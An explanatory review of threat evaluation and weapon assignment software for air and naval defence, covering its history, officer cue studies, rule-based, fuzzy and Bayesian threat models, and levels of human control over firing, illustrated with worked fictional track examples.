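# Threat evaluation and weapon assignment systems in air and naval defence: methods, comparisons and human oversight

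## What threat evaluation and weapon assignment systems do

A threat evaluation and weapon assignment (TEWA) system is software that ranks approaching aircraft, missiles and drones by the danger they pose and proposes which weapon should engage which target. Warships carry these systems, as do ground batteries that guard air bases and towns. A *defended asset* is anything the defence protects. The system keeps a *track* for every object the sensors detect, which is a running record of its position, speed, heading and identity. It gives each track a *threat value*, a number for how dangerous the object is to a defended asset. Weapon assignment, which some papers call weapon allocation, uses these values.

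### Origins

People evaluated threats and assigned weapons before there was software to help them. In the Royal Air Force's plotting rooms of the Second World War, servicewomen moved markers across a large map as radar reports came in, and commanders used the map to decide which fighters to send against which bombers. Roux and van Vuuren (2008), in *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment*, count this among the first decision aids for threat evaluation.

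*No Damned Computer is Going to Tell Me What to DO*, a first-hand history by Boslaugh, a retired US Navy captain, describes how navies still tracked aircraft by hand in 1954. Sailors picked blips off radar screens, worked out course and speed, and wrote the results backwards in grease pencil on the back of a transparent screen so that officers on the other side could read them. Each ship plotted one wedge of the sky and reported its tracks to the others by voice radio. This had worked reasonably well against propeller aircraft, but jets flew almost twice as fast. Fleet exercises in the early 1950s showed that American surface ships could not cope with a massed attack by jets and missiles, a result the Navy kept top secret. After two generations of analogue computers had failed, two officers conceived the digital Naval Tactical Data System in 1955, and the Navy finished testing it at sea in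 1962.

*Building the U.S. Navy's First Seagoing Digital System*, a chapter of a history on the Engineering and Technology History Wiki (ETHW), describes how that system's threat evaluation and weapon assignment (TEWA) program was developed. A committee of thirteen tabulated the existing rules of anti-air warfare, then devised further rules to exploit the computers' speed and memory. The resulting program, the largest subprogram in the system, ranked tracks by threat and recommended weapons to use against them.

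### One engagement, from detection to result

To illustrate the steps, suppose a warship has the three tracks below on its displays. The numbers are fictional. IFF (identification friend or foe) is a radio query that friendly aircraft should answer correctly.

| Track | Description | Range | Speed | Closest approach | Time to closest approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Aircraft off its air lane, no IFF reply | 60 km | 220 m/s | 8 km | 270 s |
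| B | Fast, low, inbound | 24 km | 300 m/s | 0 km | 80 s |
| C | Small, slow drone | 10 km | 30 m/s | 1 km | 330 s |

A threat evaluation and weapon assignment (TEWA) system starts with radar returns and other signals. A single return proves little, so software links detections that recur over time into a track. *Real-Time Three-Dimensional Graphics Display for Antiair Warfare Command and Control*, by Dennehy, Nesbitt and Sumey, describes this process for a TEWA prototype that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory was building for the US Navy in 1994. The ships of a force then exchange their tracks, and they may be following more than a hundred aircraft at once.

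*Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2007), a review that uses a land-based battery as its model, gives the fullest public account of the later steps. When several sensors track the same aircraft, track management merges their tracks into one system track. A human air picture manager then makes the first important judgement, checking the IFF result and the airspace rules, and can change the track's identity, its aircraft type or the number of aircraft it represents.

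The TEWA software typically receives only tracks marked hostile or unknown, and it treats them all as threats. An airliner that has strayed from its lane with a faulty transponder could therefore be given a threat value and a proposed weapon, and the ranking would not show that its identity was in doubt. Roux and van Vuuren recommend keeping identification out of the TEWA software. This makes the design cleaner, but the software then carries forward every identification error made earlier, such as the one that preceded the US cruiser Vincennes's shootdown of an Iranian airliner in 1988.

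Threat evaluation takes in the system tracks, the positions of the defended assets and stored knowledge of how aircraft attack, and it puts out a ranked list. The American program of the 1960s started from geometry. For each hostile or unidentified track, as ETHW records, it computed the closest point of approach to the defended area and the time of reaching it, and then took account of speed, altitude, heading relative to the asset, weapons (if known), raid size and whether anyone had confirmed the target as hostile. With the ship at the origin, a track at position *r* with constant velocity *v* relative to the ship reaches its closest point after a time

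*t* = −(*r* · *v*) / (*v* · *v*),

at a distance |*r* + *vt*|. Track A lies 59.5 km east and 8 km north of the ship and flies due west, so *t* is 59,500/220, or about 270 seconds, and the aircraft passes 8 km to the north.

Track B ranks first on both time and miss distance. A arrives sooner than C but C passes closer, so their order depends on how much weight each cue (a single observable fact) gets. Geometry cannot determine which cue should count for more, which is one reason researchers have asked officers how they weigh them.

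Weapon assignment uses the ranked list, the predicted flight paths and the state of the weapons to propose pairings of weapons and threats. The 1960s program checked whether each ship and interceptor aircraft carried a weapon that could reach the attacker before the attacker released its own. It then displayed the recommended platform and the expected point of impact. The ship's weapons coordinator could ask for trial intercepts from other platforms, choose a different pairing or add weapons, and a line joining weapon and target then appeared on the displays of every participating ship. Benaskeur (2009), in *Combat Resource Management (11bm) Applied Research Project (ARP)*, a Canadian defence research report, separates planning (which weapon engages which threat) from scheduling (when each engagement starts and ends), and argues that a ship has to solve them together because its weapons share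 scarce equipment such as guidance radars.

In the battery that Roux and van Vuuren describe, a proposal becomes an engagement when the fire control operator sends an engagement order. The operator may first send a warning so that the crew of the gun or launcher can begin to track the target. The crew's commander replies that the unit will comply or that it cannot, and is the person who fires. Reports of tracking, firing and success or failure go back to the operator and the software. If the target survives, it returns to the list with less time left. Firing, checking the result and firing again only if necessary is called *shoot-look-shoot*, and it takes time that a defender may not have. If an interceptor takes 30 seconds to meet B and the crew needs 10 more to judge the result, 40 of the original 80 seconds remain for everything else.

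### Capability and intent

Threat consists of an object's *capability* to do harm and its *intent* to do so. Roux and van Vuuren infer capability from the size of a formation, its nearness to the asset, and its weapons and sensors. They infer intent from speed, heading and altitude relative to the asset, fire-control radar emissions, the pattern of past movement, and attempts to evade or deceive.

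The line between capability and intent is less firm than their definitions suggest. In *Eficiencia computacional vs. optimalidad en la asignación de arma-blanco*, an article in Chile's *Revista de Marina*, naval lieutenant Carrasco Vidal (2025) classes speed, heading and altitude as capability, and infers intent from departures from an air lane, aggressive manoeuvres and failure to meet identification criteria. So the same measurement can count towards capability or intent, depending on the designer, and a single threat value does not show which of them produced it. Track C might carry a camera or an explosive, so its capability is in doubt. If track A is a combat aircraft, the doubt is nearly all about its intent.

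Intent is the harder part to assess, for three reasons that Roux and van Vuuren credit to an earlier work. One is that the evidence is scattered in time and place. To keep tracking an aircraft, software needs only measurements from a small region, because physics limits how far the aircraft can have moved since the last one. Evidence about the pilot's purpose might include an intelligence report from last week or a take-off hundreds of kilometres away, and no similar limit narrows the search.

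The evidence can also be of any type. A flight schedule, a radio call and a burst of radar energy may all be relevant to track A, and an item that nobody listed in advance may be decisive. The review compares this to detective work, which is opportunistic and hard to turn into a procedure.

Threat evaluation also lacks good causal models. Engineers can write equations for how a missile turns, but nobody has comparable equations for how a pilot's aims, orders and fears produce a flight path. A descent towards a ship could come from an attack run, a navigation error or an approach to a nearby airport.

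This argument concerns the structure of the problem and includes no error rates, but it seems right as far as it goes. In the doctoral thesis *Evaluating the Performance of TEWA Systems*, Johansson (2010) likewise calls inferring whether a target is hostile "far from a trivial task". Carrasco Vidal goes further and concludes that the human operator is irreplaceable in judging intent. The three reasons don't quite support that conclusion, because the officer faces the same scattered evidence as the software, has no better documented theory of the pilot's mind, and may have 80 seconds. Establishing whether officers judge intent better than software would require empirical evidence.

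### One asset or several, one threat or all of them

A ship that defends only itself is doing *point defence* and needs one threat value for each track. A battery that guards several assets is doing *area defence* and needs a threat value for every pair of track and asset, as well as a ranking of how much each asset matters. If there were a town 8 km north of the ship in the example, track A, which would miss the ship by 8 km, would fly straight over the town, and its threat value to the town might be far higher than its value to the ship. According to Roux and van Vuuren, most systems that combined threat evaluation and weapon assignment at the turn of the century were naval and evaluated threats to one asset, the ship, while land batteries typically had several assets to defend, far apart and of unequal priority.

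Weapon assignment may also cover more than one ship. For a single ship, it means deciding which of its own weapons suits the threat, but across a force it means deciding which ship or battery should engage, possibly to protect someone else.

A system can assign weapons in two ways. *Threat-by-threat* assignment starts at the top of the list, gives that threat the best available weapon, and moves down. *Multi-threat* assignment considers all the threats together and looks for the best overall result. The two methods give different results in a simple example. The crew has already declared track A hostile, and the ship has one missile and one gun ready. The *kill probability*, the chance that one shot destroys the target, is as follows (again, the numbers are fictional).

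| Weapon | Against A | Against B |
|---|---|---|
| Missile | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Gun | 0 (out of reach) | 0.7 |

A system that assigns weapons one threat at a time gives B the missile, which has a kill probability of 0.8 against B, compared with 0.7 for the gun. That leaves only the gun for A, and it is useless against A. A system that considers both threats together assigns the gun to B and the missile to A. This lowers the kill probability against B by 0.1 and raises it against A by 0.7, which is better unless B's threat value is more than seven times A's. The choice of weapon can therefore depend on numbers from threat evaluation, including uncertain estimates of intent.

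Assigning weapons one threat at a time is quick and easy to follow, but it falls furthest short of the best possible assignment when weapons are few and threats are many. Treating assignment as an optimisation problem makes it possible to measure that shortfall. A procedure that considers one pairing at a time can also easily miss interference between weapons. Benaskeur gives the example of a decoy cloud that hampers the defender's own guidance radar.

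### Who decides to fire

In 1962, some of the officers due to command new American missile frigates told the project office that they would not switch on the ships' digital system, because they did not want a computer to fire their nuclear-tipped missiles. As Boslaugh recalls, the project officers replied that the system was an aid to judgement and would never fire on its own. Later in the decade, the missile firing key moved to a panel of the digital system. Boslaugh explains in *Moving the Firing Key to NTDS* that the computers took over several functions of older analogue equipment, including safety checks and the assessment of an engagement's result, while a human engagement controller still selected and fired the missile.

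Three terms describe the possible arrangements. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each engagement. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts unless a person stops it. In *fully automatic* operation the system completes the engagement with no human step. Roux and van Vuuren report a finer scale of five levels from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley:

- Manual: the person does everything.
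- Advisory: the computer suggests options, and the person chooses and acts.
- Consensual: the computer recommends one action and carries it out if the person consents.
- Monitored: the computer chooses and acts unless a person vetoes it.
- Fully automated: the computer does the whole task alone.

Advisory and consensual control both keep a human in the loop, but the operator chooses among options under advisory control and approves a single option under consensual control. Under monitored control, the human is "on the loop".

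Having a human in the loop rather than on the loop matters when the officer does nothing. If the software proposes engaging track B with 20 seconds left to fire usefully, the officer may be busy with track A for all of that time. A ship with a human in the loop then doesn't fire and may be hit. With a human on the loop, the ship fires anyway, and if B is a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF set, this kills people on its own side.

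The degree of automation varies. At the time of the 2007 review, South African doctrine required the fire control operator to send each engagement order by hand. Naval systems often ran fully automatically where the main threat was missiles launched from a distance. The likely reason, according to Dennehy and colleagues, is that a ship may detect an anti-ship missile only seconds before impact. Automation can also differ between steps. On a ship where no weapon fires without a person's order, software can still build and rank tracks unaided, so the person giving the order depends on a ranking that nobody approved.

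### What outsiders can know

Public evidence about these systems includes interviews with officers about how they judge threats, mathematical proofs about weapon assignment, tests of algorithms against simulated raids, and studies of operators working with decision aids. It also includes investigators' reconstructions of mistaken shootdowns, some trial and combat results, and legal analyses of what human oversight the law requires.

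Far less is public about the software in service. Development is expensive, and Roux and van Vuuren write that the inner workings of such systems typically stay secret, so each new design team repeats some of the work of earlier ones. Attackers keep information secret too. Threat models need data on how enemy aircraft carry out their attacks, and they describe such data as especially hard to get, even though the accuracy of the results usually depends heavily on them.

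Secrecy also makes the published judgements hard to check. Benaskeur wrote in 2009 that the shipboard systems then in service generally gave little support for decisions in complex, fast-moving situations. He may well have been right, but he was reporting on a project to build better ones, and outsiders cannot test his claim against the software. They can describe the American program from the 1960s in more detail than any other, and much of that detail comes from Boslaugh, who worked on the project.

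## Studies of how officers judge threat, and the rules built on them

Geometry did not show whether track A or track C was the greater threat to the example ship. Around 2000, Michael Liebhaber of Pacific Science & Engineering, a San Diego contractor, ran a series of studies with several colleagues on how US Navy personnel make such judgements. *Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) summarises the results and describes a program based on them. Other designers soon used the research, including those who built the three programs in *Three Simulation Models of Naval Air Defense*.

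The Navy's TADMUS programme had already produced a prototype decision aid that listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of a track. Experienced users complained that its automatic ranking of threats was too simple, so the researchers studied how people ranked threats themselves. They began with cognitive task analysis, which breaks an expert's work down into the judgements it requires, then ran experiments and later built a computer model. The participants had served at sea for an average of three and a half years in air defence roles, in the operations rooms of ships with the Navy's Aegis combat system.

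### The cues officers use

The researchers identified 18 cues:

- Identity and background: country of origin, IFF response, intelligence reports, radar emissions, and whether the aircraft visibly carries weapons.
- Position and movement: altitude, speed, course, range, closest point of approach, recent manoeuvres, nearness to an air lane, whether the aircraft is over land or water, and whether the ship is within reach of its weapons.
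- Surroundings: number of aircraft in the formation, coordination with other tracks, nearby friendly forces, and visibility.

Participants typically used only 6 to 13 of these cues for any one aircraft. The researchers weighted each cue by how often and how early participants used it. The six cues with the highest weights were, in order, origin, IFF response, intelligence reports, altitude, nearness to an air lane, and radar emissions.

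The American program of the 1960s started with speed, range and closest approach, but none of these is among the top six cues. Most of the six help identify the aircraft. This is hard to reconcile with the advice to keep identification out of TEWA software, because a system built that way computes its threat values mainly from cues that officers consult later, if at all.

However, the weights measure attention, and a cue can attract attention without being a good indicator of danger. Officers may look at origin first because it separates friend from enemy well, or because the console makes it easy to find.

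### Templates

Participants began by assuming a type of aircraft, such as an airliner or a tactical military aircraft. Each assumption came with a set of cues to check, a range of expected values for each cue, and a baseline threat rating, which the researchers together call a *template*. Participants who assumed a track was an airliner checked some, but not all, of the same cues as those who assumed it was a military aircraft. They checked the cues in groups and in a fairly fixed order, starting with origin and IFF, then intelligence, altitude and air lane, and then radar emissions.

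The better a track fitted its template, the lower the threat rating it received. The researchers saw no sign that participants switched templates when a cue did not fit. In about 36% of such cases, participants explained the misfit, either by attributing it to an outside cause or by assuming an intention behind the aircraft's behaviour that would account for it. One conflicting value among the six most important cues was often enough to change a rating, while the overall pattern of the data had less influence.

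The officer's judgment of track A therefore depends heavily on the first guess. An officer who first takes the track for an airliner may blame the missing IFF reply on a broken transponder and the departure from the air lane on a storm. Each explanation is reasonable, but the officer may never ask how likely both are to be true. An officer who starts from a military template can just as easily explain away an airliner's altitude.

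### The algorithm, applied to track A

Liebhaber and Feher describe a rule-based program that follows the same process and rates each track from 1 (low) to 7 (high). It works as follows:

1. Start with a template, its baseline rating and a fit of 100%.
2. Read the six weightiest cues. If a value falls outside the expected range, reduce the fit by the weight of that cue.
3. Adjust the threat rating for each cue by an amount derived from officers' judgements. For an aircraft near a coast, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 and a speed of 500 knots adds 1.8.
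4. Stop if all six values are as expected. Otherwise continue through the template's other cues, raising the fit for each expected value and lowering it for each unexpected one.
5. Stop when the fit returns to 100% or no cues remain.

The table shows these steps for track A with an airliner template and a baseline rating of 2.0. The weights, the adjustments other than the one for speed, and the observations not given in the earlier example are fictional. A flies at 220 m/s (428 knots), and linear interpolation between the two published speed adjustments gives 1.3.

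| Cue | Observed | Expected? | Fit | Adjustment | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Civilian airport | Yes | 100% | −0.3 | 1.7 |
| IFF | No reply | No | 82% | +1.2 | 2.9 |
| Intelligence | No warning | Yes | 82% | 0 | 2.9 |
| Altitude | 7,000 m | Yes | 82% | −0.1 | 2.8 |
| Air lane | Outside it | No | 72% | +0.8 | 3.6 |
| Radar emissions | Weather radar | Yes | 72% | −0.4 | 3.2 |
| Speed | 428 knots | Yes | 78% | +1.3 | 4.5 |
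| Course | Towards the ship's area | No | 73% | +0.5 | 5.0 |
| Closest approach | 8 km | No | 69% | +0.4 | 5.4 |
| Range | 60 km | Yes | 72% | −0.2 | 5.2 |

The speed is normal for an airliner, so it improves the fit, but it also raises the threat rating by 1.3 because the program calculates fit and threat separately. If A had answered the IFF query and stayed in its lane, the program would have stopped after six cues with a rating of about 1.2, without using course or closest approach. Stopping early saves time, but a wrong value among the first six cues can end the examination too soon.

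The choice of template matters as much as any cue. If A were matched to a military template, with a baseline of 3.5 and the same adjustments, it would finish at 6.7 instead of 5.2. Liebhaber and Feher inferred that participants were using templates but did not study how they formed or chose them, so the algorithm's first step has the least evidence behind it.

The program may also conflict with the findings. The officers' ratings did not depend on how many cues they examined. The program reads extra cues only when something looks wrong, so the tracks it rates most suspicious will tend to be those on which it has read the most cues.

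### What agreement with officers proves

The researchers ran the program on data from one of their experiments and compared its ratings with those of 17 experienced participants. The correlation was 0.708 (p = 0.022), and the program's ratings fell within the range of variation among the experts. Like the experts, it rated enemy tracks significantly higher than friendly ones.

This is decent evidence that the program partly reflects how officers rate threats, but the test was small. A correlation of 0.708 has a p-value of 0.022 with ten data points, so the comparison probably covered about ten tracks, however many officers rated them. For a sample that size, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is roughly 0.14 to 0.93. The cue ranking also came from the same set of experiments as the test data, which makes agreement more likely than it would be on fresh data.

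A correlation also doesn't measure the overall level of the ratings, so a program that rated every track two points too high would score just as well. Requiring a program to fall within the range of human variation is a weak test if officers vary a lot, and Roux and van Vuuren report that operators' methods of evaluating threats typically differ significantly.

More fundamentally, the test measured agreement with officers, who may be wrong. Nobody compared the ratings with what the aircraft went on to do. If most officers misjudged airliners climbing out of a nearby airport, a program that made the same error would earn a higher correlation than one that rated the airliners correctly.

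Roux and van Vuuren write that a threat evaluation system will sell only if it confirms what the operator already thinks. Liebhaber and Feher want a system to produce a priority list that closely matches human lists and to protect users from anchoring and confirmation bias. These aims conflict when the human lists contain those biases.

### If-then rules and weighted scores

Combat systems commonly use algorithms based on military doctrine, and many rely on if-then rules, according to Hammond's 2017 report for Australia's defence science organisation, *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare*. One of his examples assigns threat level 3 to a track that has no flight plan and makes no evasive manoeuvres. Designers can arrange such rules in a decision tree, where each result determines the next check. For example, if the IFF check fails, the program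 checks the platform type, and if the platform is military, it checks whether the fire-control radar is on.

Hammond considers these rules unsatisfactory for anything beyond simple assessments, because sensor data are uncertain and often incomplete, while the tree requires a definite answer at every branch. Suppose a path through the tree has four questions, and each answer based on sensor data has an independent 80% chance of being correct. All four answers will then be correct only 41% of the time (0.8⁴), but the threat level at the end of the path does not show this uncertainty.

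A weighted score avoids the branching. The designer converts each cue to a score *s* between 0 and 1, gives it a weight *w*, and adds up the results:

threat value = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … , where the weights sum to 1.

Suppose a system scores speed as a fraction of 400 m/s and scores miss distance as 1 at zero, falling to 0 at 10 km. Track A then scores 0.55 for speed and 0.2 for miss distance, and track C scores 0.075 and 0.9. With equal weights, C ranks first, with 0.49 to A's 0.38. With weights of 0.7 for speed and 0.3 for miss distance, A ranks first, with 0.45 to C's 0.32.

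The scales matter as much as the weights. If the miss-distance score falls to 0 at 50 km instead of 10 km, both tracks count as close, and A ranks first even with equal weights (0.70 to 0.53). An operator who can see and adjust the weights may not know that the scale determined the order.

Designers can avoid explicit weights by combining cues into a physical quantity. Hammond defines *time before hit* as the time to the closest point of approach plus the time the object would then need to turn and fly straight to the asset. That gives about 307 seconds for A and 363 for C, so A ranks first. The formula has a clear meaning, but it does not account for whether either object intends to make the turn.

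### Surface vessels

Liebhaber also studied how officers judge ships and boats. *A Category Based Threat Evaluation Model Using Platform Kinematics Data* (Çöçelli and Arkın, 2017) lists the cues from that study. Many match the cues for aircraft: speed, heading, range, radar emissions, weapon reach, nearby friendly forces and coordinated activity. The list for ships replaces the air lane with a sea lane, omits altitude and IFF, and adds cargo, destination, recent history and voice contact with the vessel. The likely reason is that a ship usually moves slowly enough for someone to radio it and ask where it is going.

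The order of importance also differs. For surface vessels, officers rank platform type, weapon reach, radar emissions and origin or flag highest, followed by range, heading, closest approach and speed. (The account is not entirely consistent, since platform type and flag are near the top of the ranking but missing from the list of cues.) In both settings, officers put identity and type ahead of movement.

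Çöçelli and Arkın, who work for the Turkish defence company Aselsan, designed their own system for small naval vessels that lack the equipment to observe most of those leading cues. Its only inputs are whether a track is in the air or on the surface and how it is moving in two dimensions. The system scores each kinematic cue, with different weights for air and surface tracks. A surface vessel that changes speed gets a higher score, and slowing down counts for more than speeding up. For aircraft, the system scores manoeuvres instead of deceleration.

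The designers started from the officer studies but adjusted the weights after watching how the algorithms behaved in trial runs, so the final weights partly reflect their own judgement. The system also ranks aircraft and surface vessels in separate lists, so a crew facing an approaching boat and aircraft would still have to decide which to prioritise.

### Three tiers of models

Roux and van Vuuren propose running simple and complex models side by side, because the data that the complex ones need may be missing.

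Alerts are the lowest tier. An *absolute* alert goes off when an aircraft breaks a fixed rule, for example by entering a prohibited zone or using electronic countermeasures. A *relative* alert goes off when an aircraft departs from its own past behaviour. If track A has averaged 220 m/s with a standard deviation of 5 m/s, an alert set at three standard deviations would go off above 235 m/s or below 205 m/s. Setting alerts requires very little knowledge of the enemy. They can direct a busy operator's attention, but they cannot rank aircraft.

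The middle tier uses an aircraft's movement relative to each defended asset to calculate a threat value between 0 and 1. Some models measure urgency, such as the time the aircraft would need to reach the asset if it turned as sharply as it could and flew straight there. Others measure direction, such as how squarely the aircraft is heading for the asset or how close it will pass. The system then adds up each aircraft's threat values, weighting each one by the asset's priority. Suppose track A scores 0.2 against a ship with a priority of 0.7, and 1.0 against a town it will fly over, which has a priority of 0.3. A's combined value is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.44. If the two priorities are swapped, the value is 0.76. The priorities a commander sets before the battle can therefore move an aircraft up the threat list without any change in its behaviour.

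The top tier estimates the probability that an aircraft will destroy a given asset. In simplified form, this is the product of four probabilities: that the aircraft is hostile, that it will attack if hostile, that it will hit if it attacks, and that a hit will put the asset out of action. For example, if these are 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the result is 0.06. The full model makes these estimates for every combination of aircraft type, weapon and attack technique that the enemy might use. It also compares the flight path so far with the stages of each technique.

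Unlike the two lower tiers, this model accounts for doubt about identity. If the probability that A is hostile halves, its threat value halves too. But the estimates depend on detailed knowledge of the enemy's arsenal and doctrine. Roux and van Vuuren would start with expert opinion and intelligence reports, run the model in the background, and alert the operator only when one combination became much more probable than the others.

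They would also let operators choose which models to use and switch off the probability model if they distrust its data. This allows for differences between operators, but two officers looking at the same aircraft could then see different rankings. The system must also merge the models' lists into one. Options include weighted averages and consensus ranking, but a weighted average brings back the problem of choosing weights.

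### Fuzzy rules

Yes-or-no rules give different ratings to nearly identical cases on either side of a threshold. If a rule treats any closest approach within 10 km as near, an aircraft that will pass at 9.9 km gets a different rating from one that will pass at 10.1 km, though the radar may be unable to tell them apart. Fuzzy logic replaces the threshold with a *degree of membership* between 0 and 1, so a distance can be partly near and partly wide.

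Nguyen, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *A Target Threat Assessment Method for Application in Air Defense*, set out one such method in full. It has six inputs (range, altitude, speed, miss distance, flight direction and time to closest approach) and nine rules. Experts gave the rules confidence weights of 1.0, 0.5 or 0.1. A smaller version with two inputs, three rules and entirely fictional values shows how the method works on track A.

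The first step turns measurements into degrees of membership. Let "short" time have a membership of 1 at 60 seconds, falling steadily to 0 at 360. A's 270 seconds is then 0.3 short and 0.7 long. Let "near" have a membership of 1 at zero distance, falling steadily to 0 at 20 km. A's 8 km is then 0.6 near and 0.4 wide.

In the second step, the program calculates the strength of each rule. For conditions joined by AND, it multiplies the smallest membership value by the rule's confidence weight.

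| Rule | Smallest membership | Confidence | Strength | Threat value if true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If time is short AND distance is near, threat is high | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| If time is long AND distance is near, threat is medium | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| If distance is wide, threat is low | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The last step averages the conclusions, weighted by strength:

(0.3 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1) / (0.3 + 0.6 + 0.2) = 0.54.

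Nguyen and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this step. They first merge rules that reach the same conclusion, so that strengths *a* and *b* become *a* + *b* − *ab*, and then find the centre of gravity of the resulting shape. The effect is similar, as A's value would have risen only from 0.54 to 0.55 ten seconds later. But if the designer had given the third rule full confidence, the value would have been 0.47 from the start, so fuzzy rules smooth the thresholds but do not solve the problem of weights.

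A membership of 0.6 in "near" is the degree to which that vague word fits the aircraft's distance, which may be known exactly. It is not a 60% chance that the aircraft is near. Fuzzy rules therefore do little to resolve the main doubt about track A, which is whether it is an airliner.

Rule sets can also grow large. *Target threat assessment using fuzzy sets theory* (Azimirad and Haddadnia, 2015) uses 11 inputs and 331 rules. Six inputs are measurements and five are yes-or-no facts, so three grades for each measurement would give 3⁶ × 2⁵ = 23,328 combinations. Most of the rules leave out some inputs, which keeps the number of rules down but makes it hard to check how they will interact in a case nobody has considered.

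Nine of those 11 inputs appear in Liebhaber's list of cues, but only two, IFF and altitude, are among the six most heavily weighted. The system of Nguyen and colleagues includes only one of those six, altitude. Both designs are described as drawing on expert knowledge, yet they omit most of what experienced officers look at first, probably because radar measures speed and range directly but cannot provide intelligence reports.

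### Strengths, weaknesses and replies

Hand-built methods are fast and need no records of past attacks. Nguyen and colleagues updated the threat values of dozens of simulated targets in under a second. They also ran their rules on ten simulated tracks, and the highest value went to an aircraft flying straight at the protected object from 57 km away. That result is plausible, but they had no independent ranking to compare it with, so the test provides little evidence about accuracy.

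Their other main advantage is that a user can inspect the reasons for a rating. Liebhaber and Feher propose a display with bars on one side for the cues that raise a track's rating and on the other for those that lower it. The officers they consulted preferred the labels high, medium and low to a number, because they thought a number implied more precision than the judgement had. *Autonomous Agent-Based Simulation of a Model Simulating the Human Air-Threat Assessment Process* (Ozkan, 2004) describes a program that also gives reasons with its predictions. Ozkan had been an anti-air warfare officer on a Turkish frigate. Such displays let an officer notice that a rating depends on a doubtful IFF result. They are less help in spotting a wrong weight, because a bar drawn from one looks the same as any other.

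Critics can fairly call the weights arbitrary, but a designer can vary them and report whether the ranking changes, as it did for A and C. The exact values don't matter much if the order holds across all reasonable weights. Otherwise, the operator should know that the ranking depends on them. A designer can also learn the weights from data, as Taşdemir and Atan (2026) do in *Threat assessment model in air defense systems using Artificial Neural Networks*, with a neural network that also fills in missing data. However, someone has to supply the right answers for the training examples, and if officers do, the network will learn their mistakes as well as their skill.

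Brittleness is harder to answer, because a rule set covers only the situations its designers thought of, and an opponent has good reason to create others. The tiers partly help, because simple alerts continue to work when better models lack data. In Roux and van Vuuren's design, poor altitude data can make every model that needs altitude unavailable for that round of calculation. This is safer than calculating with bad numbers, but a track may then move in the ranking because a model was unavailable, and an operator could mistake this for a change in the aircraft's behaviour.

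A program modelled on officers who do not switch templates will not switch either. But software applies the same rules to the fortieth track as to the first, and a full list of cues can draw attention to evidence that a tired officer would skip. Liebhaber and Feher recommend showing all the cues for that reason. A program could also run the airliner and military templates in parallel and show both ratings, so that users could see how the rating depends on the first guess. The officers in the studies did not work this way, but it might well be an improvement.

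None of these replies deals with missing knowledge. The same threat value of 0.5 can come from a track with strong evidence on both sides or from one about which the sensors have reported almost nothing. An officer might fire in the first case and wait for more information in the second. According to *An Application of Evidential Networks to Threat Assessment*, the main drawback of the expert systems built before 1990 was that they could not handle uncertain knowledge and imprecise evidence.

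## Modelling threat with Bayesian networks and belief functions

In the mid-1980s, computer scientists developed the *Bayesian network*, a graph of variables with conditional probabilities that a program uses to update beliefs as evidence arrives. By 2009, Bayesian networks were the main technique in the literature on assessing threats and intentions. That year, *An Application of Evidential Networks to Threat Assessment*, by Benavoli, Ristic and colleagues, proposed an alternative based on the *belief function*. A belief function can leave part of the belief uncommitted, so a program can represent not knowing whether something is a threat differently from judging the odds to be even.

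### Bayes' rule on track A

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the odds that a track is hostile before the evidence arrives. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the track is hostile, divided by its probability if the track is not. Odds of *o* correspond to a probability of *o*/(1 + *o*).

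Suppose 2% of tracks like A turn out to be hostile (the numbers in this example are fictional). The prior odds are 0.02/0.98, or 0.0204. A hostile aircraft fails to answer the IFF query with probability 0.95, and any other aircraft with probability 0.10, so a missing reply has a likelihood ratio of 9.5. It raises the odds to 0.194, a probability of 0.16. About five in six silent tracks are still not hostile, because other aircraft are so much more common.

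Track A now starts to descend towards the ship. If 60% of hostile aircraft do this and 10% of others, the likelihood ratio is 6. The odds rise to 1.16 and the probability to 0.54.

With a prior of 0.2 instead of 0.02, the same two cues give odds of 0.25 × 9.5 × 6 = 14.25, or a probability of 0.93. Two officers could therefore agree on how hostile and harmless aircraft behave, watch the same track, and still disagree about firing because they started from different priors.

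### Cues that share a cause

Multiplying the two ratios is only correct if the cues are independent, both among hostile aircraft and among harmless ones. An electrical fault could break this assumption, because it can silence a transponder and also make the crew descend towards the nearest airport. Suppose 6% of aircraft have such a fault, with these effects:

| Aircraft | No IFF reply | Descent |
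|---|---|---|
| Hostile, with or without a fault | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Not hostile, with a fault | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Not hostile, no fault | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Each cue still occurs in about 10% of harmless aircraft, but the two now occur together in 4.1% of them (0.06 × 0.90 × 0.70 + 0.94 × 0.05 × 0.06), compared with 1% if they were independent. The combined likelihood ratio therefore falls from 57 to 14, and the probability that track A is hostile falls from 0.54 to 0.22.

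| Prior | Cues independent | Cues linked by faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

Counting one fact twice is a cruder version of the same mistake. If two radars report the descent and the software multiplies the odds by 6 for each report, the probability comes out at 0.87 instead of 0.54, although the second report adds no new information about the pilot.

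### From one calculation to a network

A Bayesian network extends this calculation to many variables. Each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another that depends on it directly. Each node has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, the nodes with arrows pointing to it. The probability of any complete state of affairs is the product of one entry from each table:

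P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = P(*x*₁ | parents of *x*₁) × … × P(*x*ₙ | parents of *x*ₙ).

In the example, "hostile" and "fault" are parents of both "IFF reply" and "descent". To answer a question, the program adds the probabilities of all states consistent with the sensor reports, so it needs no special rule for missing evidence. If the radar has no altitude data, the program includes states both with and without a descent, and the result is 0.16, the same as for the missing reply alone.

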